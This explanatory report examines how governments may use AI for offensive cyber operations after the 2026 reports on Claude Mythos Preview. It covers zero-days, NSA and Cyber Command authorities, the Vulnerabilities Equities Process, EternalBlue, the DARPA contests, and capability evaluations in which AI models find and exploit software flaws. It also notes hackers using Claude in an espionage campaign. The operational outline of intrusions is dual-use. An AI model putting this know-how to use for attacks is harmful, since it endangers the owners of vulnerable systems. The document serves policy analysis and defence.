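# Government and military interest in AI for offensive cyber operations after the 2026 zero-day reports

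## Secret software flaws and how governments use them

An offensive cyber operation enters or affects someone else's computer systems without consent, either to collect information (espionage) or to disrupt or destroy something (an "effect" in military terms). Most governments run such operations. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) puts the United States among the earliest and most prolific. Jason Healey studies cyber conflict at Columbia University, and Michael Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser. Many operations rely on mistakes in software that its makers have not yet noticed. For decades, a small number of specialists found these mistakes. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit them without human help. OpenAI soon announced models with similar abilities.

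The reports led to claims that military and intelligence agencies will now develop offensive tools faster and that a dangerous arms race among states will follow. Whether these claims are right depends on how much of the work in an operation is finding flaws.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program's design or code that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner does not want. A patch is the maker's fix for the flaw. It protects only computers whose owners install it, and many owners take months to do so.

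A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attacker uses it. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to repair it. An exploit is working code, or sometimes only a procedure, that uses a flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants. A person may know exactly where a program breaks and still have no way to exploit it.

Attackers can often break in without a zero-day, using a stolen password or an old flaw on an unpatched machine. Zero-days matter most against careful targets, which is why intelligence services prize them.

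### One flaw, followed through an operation

A researcher at an intelligence agency might look for flaws in a mail server program used by thousands of companies and a foreign defence ministry. She studies the code, or works backwards from the finished program if the maker keeps the code private. She also sends a test copy many malformed messages to see which ones make it fail, a technique called fuzzing. One message with a very long attachment name crashes the server, because the program sets aside room for 256 characters but copies however many arrive, and the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory. To find this flaw, she only needed to know which software the ministry runs.

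To control the server rather than just crash it, she has to arrange the surplus characters so that it carries out her instructions. Modern operating systems load programs at unpredictable places in memory to prevent this, so she may need another flaw that leaks a memory address before she can use the first. The exploit also has to work on every version the ministry might have installed, because a failed attempt can crash the machine and bring an administrator to look at it. Making an exploit reliable can take years. Former employees of the NSA, the main American electronic spying agency, told the Washington Post anonymously in 2017 that the agency's Windows exploit EternalBlue crashed so many targets in its early days that it was nicknamed "EternalBlueScreen". They said a senior supervisor had to approve each target while the tool was unstable. The Daily Herald reprinted the article as *NSA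 never intended for its hacking tool to get out*.

The next step is to break in. Sending the exploit takes seconds, but the operators first need to know which version of the software the ministry runs, how its server connects to the internet and what security software might detect them. They also set up relay machines so that the traffic does not lead back to them, and someone with the legal authority approves the operation.

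The mail server is rarely the final goal. From there the operators collect passwords, move to other machines, install software that survives a restart, and try to look like the ministry's own administrators. A spy service may want to remain for years, but criminals usually can't. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, explained in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) that extortionists have to keep changing victims, which makes it hard to use a zero-day for long, so their best option is to deploy it quickly and widely. A service that wants to read one ministry's mail has the opposite incentive, because each extra use gives somebody another chance to discover the flaw.

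For espionage, operators copy documents slowly enough to escape notice, and analysts who know the language and the ministry interpret them. To stop a radar or a pumping station at a chosen time, attackers instead have to learn how that particular equipment works, perhaps rehearse on a copy, and judge what else will fail with it. They will probably lose their access once they act.

As a rough judgement, the steps differ in this way:

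| Step | Software skill | Intelligence about the target | Legal approval | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | High | Low | Low | Varies |
| Writing a reliable exploit | High | Some | Low | Some |
| Gaining entry | Medium | High | High | Some |
| Staying hidden | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Collecting data | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Causing an effect | Medium to high | High | High | High |

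An agency that received a hundred new flaws would still have the same number of lawyers and the same few people who understood the ministry's network. But it would have less reason to ration its flaws, and could use them on targets that previously did not justify the risk of losing them.

### The NSA and Cyber Command

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command do most of this work. The NSA, which the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as the country's largest spy agency, collects foreign communications and data and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Cyber Command defends the Pentagon's networks, helps protect critical infrastructure, and supplies cyber operations to commanders elsewhere in the armed forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

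Its operational arm, the Cyber Mission Force, had 133 teams and around 6,200 people when it reached full capacity in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026). Combat mission teams carry out operations for regional and other military commands. National mission teams watch foreign hackers and try to block or defeat them. Protection teams guard military networks, and support teams provide analysis and planning.

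One officer leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, an arrangement known in Washington as the dual hat. When Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command in 2009, the Pentagon placed it alongside the NSA at Fort Meade in Maryland so that it could use the NSA's staff, infrastructure and expertise. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the dual hat was meant to be temporary.

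Defenders of the single-leader arrangement now have a better argument than convenience, which is that an attack on a network usually starts from what spies have learned about it. At an April 2025 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, a senator credited the single leader with "tight integration of cyber and intelligence operations". A 2022 study for the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence similarly concluded that separate leaders would make protecting the country "more costly and less decisive". The public knows that conclusion through General Timothy Haugh, who himself held both posts, and the Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress could order an independent study. Critics worry about giving one person so much power. They also see a conflict of interest, because a spy wants to keep access to a network secret, while a commander may want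 to use it up in an attack.

The Trump administration considered splitting the leadership of Cyber Command and the NSA but dropped the idea, according to unnamed officials in The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the dual hat as in force. General Joshua Rudd now holds both posts. The Senate confirmed him by 71 votes to 29 on 10 March 2026, nearly a year after President Trump dismissed Haugh. Rudd came from special operations and had a limited background in cyber, as DefenseScoop (2026) noted. Under him, the NSA plans to reorganise into five mission centres starting in October 2026, including new ones for AI, China and cyber (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*).

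The shared leader of the NSA and Cyber Command works under different laws in each role. Title 10 of the US Code governs the armed forces and authorizes Cyber Command's operations. Title 50 covers intelligence, and Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, authorizes much of the NSA's collection abroad. The president must personally approve a finding for covert action, in which the government intends to hide its role. Since 2018, however, Congress has treated secret military cyber operations as ordinary military activity that needs no finding. The Pentagon must notify the armed services committees of the sensitive ones.

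That same year the first Trump administration issued a classified memorandum, NSPM-13, that delegated to the defence secretary the authority to approve certain cyber operations with effects. Its text is secret, so outsiders know it only through officials' descriptions, including a Joint Staff official's reported remark that it made coordination among agencies faster.

International law also distinguishes spying from attack. No treaty bans peacetime espionage as such, but a cyber operation that did as much damage as a bombing could count as an unlawful use of force. The distinction is much harder to make on the victim's network, where a defender who finds an intruder has to guess at the purpose, because the same access can be used to read email or wipe disks. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, told senators in 2025 that China was keeping access to American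 infrastructure to be ready to attack in a crisis.

### Where the flaws come from

Government researchers find some flaws, and contractors find others on the government's behalf. Allied governments share some, and brokers sell others, often with finished exploits. The fullest public account of these channels is *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, in the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, Zero Day.

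A government that buys a software flaw may not be the only buyer. Sellers who want several customers demand a non-disclosure agreement, and an opinion article in Common Dreams (2016) said that the industry resisted clauses that would give the United States exclusive rights. The US government may therefore be keeping secret a flaw that another government has also bought.

Nobody outside government knows how many flaws the United States holds. Healey estimated in 2016 that the NSA had dozens, and told the Defcon hacker conference that he had expected hundreds. He based the estimate on interviews, public documents and budget figures, and Fortune (2016) reported that he had only "moderate confidence" in it. Even a small stock can be valuable because some flaws stay secret for years.

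### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Keeping a flaw secret leaves the government's own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the American procedure for deciding whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it secret for use. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome.

The government created the process in 2010 and kept it classified until 2014. Between 2010 and 2013, Daniel told Zero Day, only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and it did so internally without bringing them up to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. The White House revived the process in 2014 and published a revised charter in November 2017. It works as follows:

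1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, not yet public, sends a description to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other members. They include the CIA, the Justice, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments, and Cyber Command.
3. Members have five days to respond with any stake they have in the matter, offensive or defensive.
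4. Experts from the agencies argue the case. If they cannot agree, the review board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to inform the maker. If it chooses secrecy, it looks at the decision again every year.
6. If officials learn that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a flaw the government has kept, members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

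The board also has intermediate options. It can warn only selected organisations, restrict how agencies use the flaw, or let the maker know by unspecified "indirect means".

Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, explained the charter in a statement reprinted by Sauter (2017) in *Document*. The board weighs four kinds of interest. Defensive questions include how widely people use the product, how badly an attacker could hurt them, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw independently, and whether enough users would install a patch. The board weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, including whether agencies have another way to get the same result. The other two interests are the government's relations with industry and with foreign partners.

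The charter makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. It is less clear how the board turns these considerations into a decision. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who used to work at Microsoft, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for the risk, and that even Microsoft struggles to learn where other companies have embedded its code.

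A larger gap is that flaws are exempt from review if agencies buy them under a non-disclosure agreement or receive them from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. The agency must report these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many it has excluded, but the board does not vote on them.

Officials have long claimed that the government discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviews. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives the only public annual figure, 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023. Ten of those were flaws that the board had considered in earlier years. If the 90 percent rate held that year, the board kept about four secret. The office did not publish the rate or the number of exempt flaws, and it does not collect information on how many of the 39 the makers later patched.

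The law requires only the reports to Congress's intelligence committees. The rest is policy that a president can rewrite "with the stroke of a pen", as a critic put it in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). Healey and Daniel argue that the policy now needs to change because AI is finding so many flaws.

Few people in the field want the government to disclose every software flaw it finds. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, called that "unilateral disarmament". The agency does not always keep flaws secret, however. In 2020 it told Microsoft about a severe Windows flaw instead of exploiting it, as described in OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process*.

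### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue is the best-known case of a government losing control of a software flaw it had kept secret. The NSA used it against versions of Microsoft Windows for more than five years. One former employee called the intelligence haul "unreal", and another compared using the tool to "fishing with dynamite". Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but they kept it secret. These details come from unnamed former staff, and the NSA did not answer the Washington Post's requests for comment.

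In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The agency learned that it had also lost its EternalBlue exploit and warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers released the exploit. Hackers who knew only about the flaw would have had to write their own exploit, but with the finished one even a novice could cause damage.

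On 12 May 2017 attackers released WannaCry, which combined EternalBlue with code that spread by itself from machine to machine. It locked the files on infected computers and demanded payment. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. Britain's National Audit Office reported in *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services. Health officials counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total at over 19,000. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The disruption would have been worse if a security researcher had not triggered a hidden off-switch in the code that evening.

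People disagree about whether the disclosure process failed here. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, argued that it had worked, since the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw and Microsoft produced a patch. He thought the mistake was that no senior official told the public how serious the flaw was. Critics asked what would have happened if the thieves had published in 2014, or before Microsoft had a patch ready. The dates support the critics on one point, because the NSA was already using EternalBlue in the years when, by Daniel's account, nobody above the agency was reviewing such decisions.

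By the time WannaCry struck, though, the flaw was no longer a zero-day, as a patch had been available for about two months. The health service's technology body had sent alerts in March and April. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but nobody had installed the update. In June 2017 another destructive program, NotPetya, exploited the same flaw, as reported in The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017).

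## 2016 to March 2026: military programmes before the laboratories' reports

Ten years before Anthropic's report, the US military was already paying for automated systems that find software flaws. Its research agency, DARPA, ran two public contests, and in 2025 Congress gave Cyber Command $250 million for AI. Showing that the April 2026 reports made governments speed up would require evidence of a change from this earlier growth.

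### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, had seven computers hack one another without human help on a stage in Las Vegas. The contest ran for 96 rounds over about nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event.

DARPA wrote new programs for the contest and hid flaws in them. Each machine had a few minutes to find the flaws, patch its own copies and write exploits against its rivals. The scoring rewarded attack as well as defence. The pseudonymous fuzyll explains in *The Only Winning Move* that a machine that proved a flaw in the qualifying round scored two points instead of one on that part of the test. In the final, a machine's security score depended entirely on whether its rivals' exploits worked.

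The $2 million first prize went to Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure. The company's co-founder David Brumley described the method in IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*. Mayhem used neither a language model nor the program's source code. It combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which turns a path through a program into an equation and solves it for the input that leads there. If a program fails only when one field holds a particular ten-digit number, a fuzzer may guess for years, but solving the equation gives the number at once. Mayhem passed such inputs to its fuzzer, which tried many variations on them. When Mayhem found a flaw, it wrote a working exploit.

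The results were modest. Stortz (2017), in *Re*, a mailing-list post, quotes figures from Chris Eagle, a security researcher who said he was not speaking for DARPA. The machines proved flaws in 20 of the 82 sets of programs. Most were simple overflows like the one in the mail server example, and Eagle thought only one successful exploit involved the harder kind of memory corruption. The programs also ran on a stripped-down operating system that allowed only seven kinds of request, while an ordinary system allows hundreds. However, in at least five of the 20 sets, the machines found flaws that the organisers had not planted.

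Mayhem crashed after round 40 but still won because its lead was so large. It then played against human teams at the Defcon hacker conference and came last, though it was briefly ahead of some of them. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, had predicted that any other finish would be "shocking" (DARPA, 2016).

Mayhem had already done better on ordinary software. In 2014 ForAllSecure's engineers ran it on every program in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and in less than a week it reported nearly 14,000 flaws, 250 of them new. By 2019 the US government had become one of the company's first customers.

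### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to the problem in 2023, when language models could read and write code. Its AI Cyber Challenge, run with the government's health research agency, ended in August 2025. Teams built systems to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs, including curl, which transfers files, and Wireshark, which records network traffic. The organisers planted most of the flaws. They based them on old ones but wrote them afresh so that a language model could not reproduce answers from its training data.

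The most detailed study is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. Taesoo Kim, a co-author, led the winning team. In the final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for their models. A patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, but late answers lost up to half their points.

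Most teams looked for flaws in two ways at once. In the first, a language model read the code that handles incoming data, worked out the expected format, and wrote a short Python script to produce test inputs. These gave an ordinary fuzzer a much better start than random characters. In the second, the model read the program, listed suspicious places, and tried to write an input that made one of them fail. The fuzzer could slightly alter the unsuccessful inputs and sometimes turn one into a crash.

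DARPA first announced that the systems had found 77 percent of the planted flaws and patched 61 percent, across 54 million lines of code. Axios and many others reported those numbers. Those percentages were based on 70 planted flaws, but the competition's administrator later established that there were 63. The corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 54 flaws found (86 percent) and 43 patched (68 percent). At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 22 of 59 flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA's slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

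These totals combine the work of all seven systems, so they overstate what any one of them could do. The results were also not all due to AI. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs have to follow more complicated rules. Language models were most useful on the flaws that the fuzzer missed.

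Engineering failures also held the systems back. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through, and another produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. The study estimates that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Teams could therefore expect to do better the next year even without better models.

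The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C. CyberScoop reported that they wrote patches for 11, all in Java. By comparison, the whole US government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. This comparison overstates the systems' results, because any input that crashed a program counted as a flaw, and many crashes are useless to an attacker. DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task.

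### Why DARPA paid for defence, and what carries over to attack

DARPA said it ran both contests because people find and fix flaws too slowly. In 2016 it gave the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that went unnoticed for nearly two and a half years and left an estimated half a million internet servers open to theft. The agency was worried about both household appliances and "major military platforms", which increasingly depend on networked software. Walker hoped automation would eventually overcome what he called the structural advantages of attackers. By 2025 DARPA was also arguing that adversaries were using AI.

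There is no good reason to doubt this explanation. The later contest's scoring heavily favoured patches, and DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to publish their systems, which an agency seeking secret weapons would hardly have done. But anyone can download the published tools, including Cyber Command and the NSA, which the Pentagon also runs, and the Chinese and Russian services.

Attackers and defenders do much of the same work to find flaws. One task in the AI Cyber Challenge was to examine each change to a program as its developers added it. Defenders do this to stop flaws from reaching users, but a spy could run the same check on every public update to an open-source program and keep any flaws secret.

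Proving that a flaw is dangerous carries over less completely to offensive operations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* said the 2025 systems checked that a hacker could use each flaw, but the rules required only an input that made the program fail. They did not require the harder step of turning a crash into control of the machine. Mayhem and its rivals had written exploits in 2016, but only for DARPA's simplified operating system. Neither contest tested whether a machine could write a reliable exploit for modern, real-world software.

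DARPA's 2025 contestants also had help that an attacker often lacks. They had the source code, build instructions for each program, and usually ready-made entry points for testing it. An agency that wants to attack a foreign ministry's closed-source software has to work from the compiled program, as Mayhem did. Neither contest included the later steps of an operation, such as staying hidden in a network or making sense of stolen documents.

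### Early finds outside the contests

In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a small database program built into most phones and web browsers. An agent is an AI model that is given a goal and tools and carries out many steps by itself. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it appeared in an official release.

In July 2025, according to Hacker Noob Tips' *DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. Google believed that only attackers knew about the flaw and that they were preparing to exploit it. Anyone can check that the flaw existed, but Google's account of the attackers depends on its own private intelligence.

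By then general-purpose models could also do well at hacking puzzles without a specially built system around them. For *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live hacking competitions, mostly by pasting each puzzle into ChatGPT and asking for a solution. In the hardest contest GPT-5 came 25th of 368 teams, between two of the best teams in the world. GPT-5 took 35 minutes to solve one puzzle that involved breaking a custom code, while the median human team that solved it needed almost six hours.

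Competition puzzles always have a solution, and somebody has already decided that they are worth solving, but neither is guaranteed with a real target. Reworr and colleagues themselves wrote that AI could not yet run a full operation without people to guide it from one exploit to the next. They published on 7 November 2025, days before Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which hackers had used its model Claude for most of the work.

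### Money and contracts

Cyber Command had been preparing to use AI for several years. *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), published on the army's website, reports that Cyber Command's army component, Army Cyber Command, began a multi-year AI plan in spring 2023. In 2024 Cyber Command set up an AI task force inside the Cyber National Mission Force, the teams that track and block foreign hackers, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. Congress also told the command to draw up an AI roadmap, and the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026 has a separate part on AI in its cyber title, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

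The first dedicated budget line was small. Cyber Command requested $5 million for a new AI project in fiscal 2026, out of $1.3 billion for research and development, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command creates new AI program in fiscal 2026 budget*. The project would test commercial AI and set standards for labelling the command's own data. MeriTalk noted that the money was not all new, since the command moved it from its operations budget.

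Congress provided much larger sums in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. CyberScoop reported that it included $250 million for Cyber Command's "artificial intelligence lines of effort". The summary in *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20005* (2025), an entry in ETO AGORA's public archive of AI laws, confirms that Congress funded an expansion of the command's AI work as part of $1.219 billion for military AI.

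The law also provided $1 billion over four years for offensive cyber operations, mainly for Indo-Pacific Command, which covers China. *Big Beautiful Bill Includes Funding for Offensive Cyber Operations*, by Robinson and Forsythe (2025) of an American law firm, gives that figure and reports that the same law cut about $1.2 billion from civilian cyber defence. An early version of CyberScoop's article gave the offensive funding as $1 million. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the bill allowed the military to spend its money until September 2029, so the $1 billion is better compared with four years of budgets than with one.

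The Defense Department was also buying directly from AI companies. In June and July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototypes for national security work. The department's announcements did not list offensive hacking among the purposes. OpenAI mentioned cyber defence as one use of its agreement.

A much smaller contract was more directly related to offensive operations. Forbes reported in November 2025 that Cyber Command had agreed to pay up to $12.6 million to Twenty, a start-up in Virginia. Twenty advertised that it could turn weeks of manual work into automated operations against hundreds of targets at once. If it can, this would ease the shortage of skilled operators, which finding new software flaws alone would not do. But that is a sales claim, and the public has no way of knowing what Cyber Command received.

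| Money before April 2026 | Amount | Is it for AI? | Is it for attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command's AI project, fiscal 2026 request | $5 million | Yes | Unclear |
| Cyber Command's AI work, 2025 law | $250 million | Yes | Unclear |
| Offensive cyber operations, 2025 law | $1 billion over four years | Unclear | Yes |
| Agreements with four AI companies | Up to $200 million each | Yes | Not stated |
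| Contract with Twenty | Up to $12.6 million | Yes | Yes, by the company's description |

Twenty's contract is the only one of these that was clearly for both AI and offensive operations. Nobody outside government can say how much of the other money went to AI-assisted hacking, and classified budgets may include more spending on it.

### What officials expected

In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive arm of Britain's electronic spy agency, published a forecast of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027. It judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective, and would shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attacks that use it. But it thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, because skilled people would still be needed. The centre has access to secret intelligence and did not publish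 the evidence behind these judgements.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), written by an international group of experts at governments' request, measured how quickly AI agents were improving. In a year, the length of software tasks that the best agents could complete half the time had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours, judged by how long a person would need. If it kept growing at that rate for another six months, it would pass five hours by April 2026. Five hours is long enough for some serious work on a flaw, although these were mostly programming tasks and an attacker may need better odds than one in two. The group's next report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, said that progress up to 2030 might slow, continue or accelerate, and that groups linked to states were already using AI to help with cyber operations.

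### What the trend predicted for 2026

AI systems would probably have found more unknown flaws in 2026 than in 2025 even if Anthropic and OpenAI had announced nothing. The tools from DARPA's contest were public, many of their failures were ordinary engineering problems, and the models they used were improving. Defence officials already knew that AI could find flaws before the laboratories published their reports. Kathleen Fisher, a senior DARPA official, told reporters in August 2025 that the contest had "fundamentally changed our understanding of what is possible".

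Cyber Command would also have spent much more on AI without the laboratories' reports, because Congress had already given it the money and told it to plan. *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (Breaking Defense, 2026) describes a request for $138 million in fiscal 2027, but the percentage is so large mainly because the earlier project was only $5 million. A bigger AI budget in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the reports changed anything.

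The earlier record gives much less reason to expect agencies to obtain one company's model within weeks of its announcement, or presidents to loosen the rules for approving attacks because of what the model could do. If either happened after April 2026, and officials' own documents tied it to the reports, that would be better evidence of the reports' effect than any budget total.

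## April to December 2026: what the laboratories reported and who checked it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, said it did not plan to release the model to the public, and published its evidence for what the model could do. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed that Mythos could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to. DARPA's contests had not tested exploitation on ordinary modern software.

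The researchers wrote that they had not explicitly trained Mythos to do this, and that the ability had come with general improvements in programming and reasoning. If they are right, any company that makes a model good enough at programming will also make it good at hacking, whether or not it intends to.

### How Anthropic searched for flaws

The method was much simpler than the systems in DARPA's contest. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection, then ran Anthropic's coding agent, using Mythos, with a one-paragraph prompt to find a security flaw. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, and ran the program to test them. It then either reported that it had found nothing or described a flaw and supplied an input that demonstrated it.

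They ran many copies at once and gave each a different file, so that the copies would not all find the same flaw. Mythos first scored the files from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to contain something interesting. A file that only defined constants got a 1, while one that read data from the internet might get a 5. A final copy of the model went through the reports and filtered out flaws that were real but trivial.

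A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but that figure is misleading because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Anthropic looked mainly for mistakes in how programs handle memory, partly because these are easy to confirm. A standard tool detects the faulty memory access when it happens, so a flaw the model made up would not pass the check. Rating a flaw's severity takes more judgement. Contractors working for Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent and came within one level in 98 percent. Anthropic extrapolated from this sample to "thousands" of serious flaws.

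In April, Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of potential flaws. Paid reviewers had checked a sample of 198, and the public could inspect almost nothing. Maintainers, the people who look after each program, had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws, and Anthropic would not describe the others while attackers could still use them. For some of these, it published a hash, a short code calculated from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had that exact text in April. The researchers admitted that a hash does not prove that the document contains anything worthwhile.

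### What Mythos could exploit, and what it could not

In the most quoted comparison, Anthropic measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos could turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs code from web pages, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, had fixed them in the next version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times and got part of the way on 29 more.

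The 181 successes are successful attempts, not 181 different flaws. The target was also easier to attack than a real browser. According to a footnote, it imitated one Firefox process without the sandbox, the barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to get through the sandbox. Still, both models faced the same target, so the gap between them is hard to dismiss.

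Anthropic's best evidence of a complete attack was Mythos's exploit of a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system for servers. The flaw lets anyone on the internet take full control of a machine running a certain file-sharing service without needing a password. After one request, Mythos searched hundreds of files for several hours, found the flaw and wrote a working exploit with no further help. The researchers acknowledged that this was a lucky target, because the protections that usually block such an attack did not cover that code. An outside company had also shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

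Mythos failed on several harder targets. It found flaws in the core of Linux that attackers could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them because of the system's layers of defence. It did write exploits that give full control to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine, sometimes by combining three or four flaws. It also found a flaw in software that separates cloud customers, but could not turn it into a working attack. People worked with the model on the later stages of the most impressive browser attack, which began with a visit to a web page and ended with control of the operating system's core.

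Mythos could also take a compiled program, reconstruct plausible source code from it, and search that code for flaws. Anthropic reported finding some this way in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and in smartphones. These results matter more to an intelligence agency than the Firefox numbers, because agencies often lack the source code, which DARPA's 2025 finalists had. None of the flaws Anthropic reported finding this way had a public patch in April, so outsiders had to take the company's word for them.

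The researchers also tested Mythos on flaws that already had patches. They gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws, from which it chose 40 that looked exploitable, and it wrote working exploits for more than half of those 40. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The researchers estimated that writing such an exploit had usually taken a skilled person days or weeks. Since many owners install patches months late, a service that can write these exploits quickly may not need a zero-day.

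In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had been less worried about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to write exploits and join them into complete attacks. They gave this as one of the main reasons for restricting the model.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Mythos through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access so they can look for software flaws before attackers do. It began with about 50 partners, which after a month had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

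Anthropic compiled the 10,000 total from its partners, and outsiders cannot check most of it. Mozilla's figure is more convincing. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla had no reason to have its engineers fix imaginary flaws, though some of the 271 may have been of little use to an attacker.

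Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project in June, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total number of organisations with access to Mythos at about 200 and reported that Anthropic would not name the new ones.

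Anthropic has also been searching open-source programs separately from its partners, and it publishes running totals for these. The May figures in the table combine its update with a copy of its dashboard on the security mailing list of Openwall (2026). The November figures come from a later version of the dashboard by Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
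| Candidates from the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated serious) | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The first row is the easiest to misuse because it counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crashes or hypotheses that a model produced, before anyone has checked them. The November column also covers all of Anthropic's models, not just Mythos. In May, the reviewers confirmed a high or critical rating for 1,094 (62 percent) of the 1,752 flaws that the model had rated that way. This was lower than the near-perfect agreement on the first 198, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

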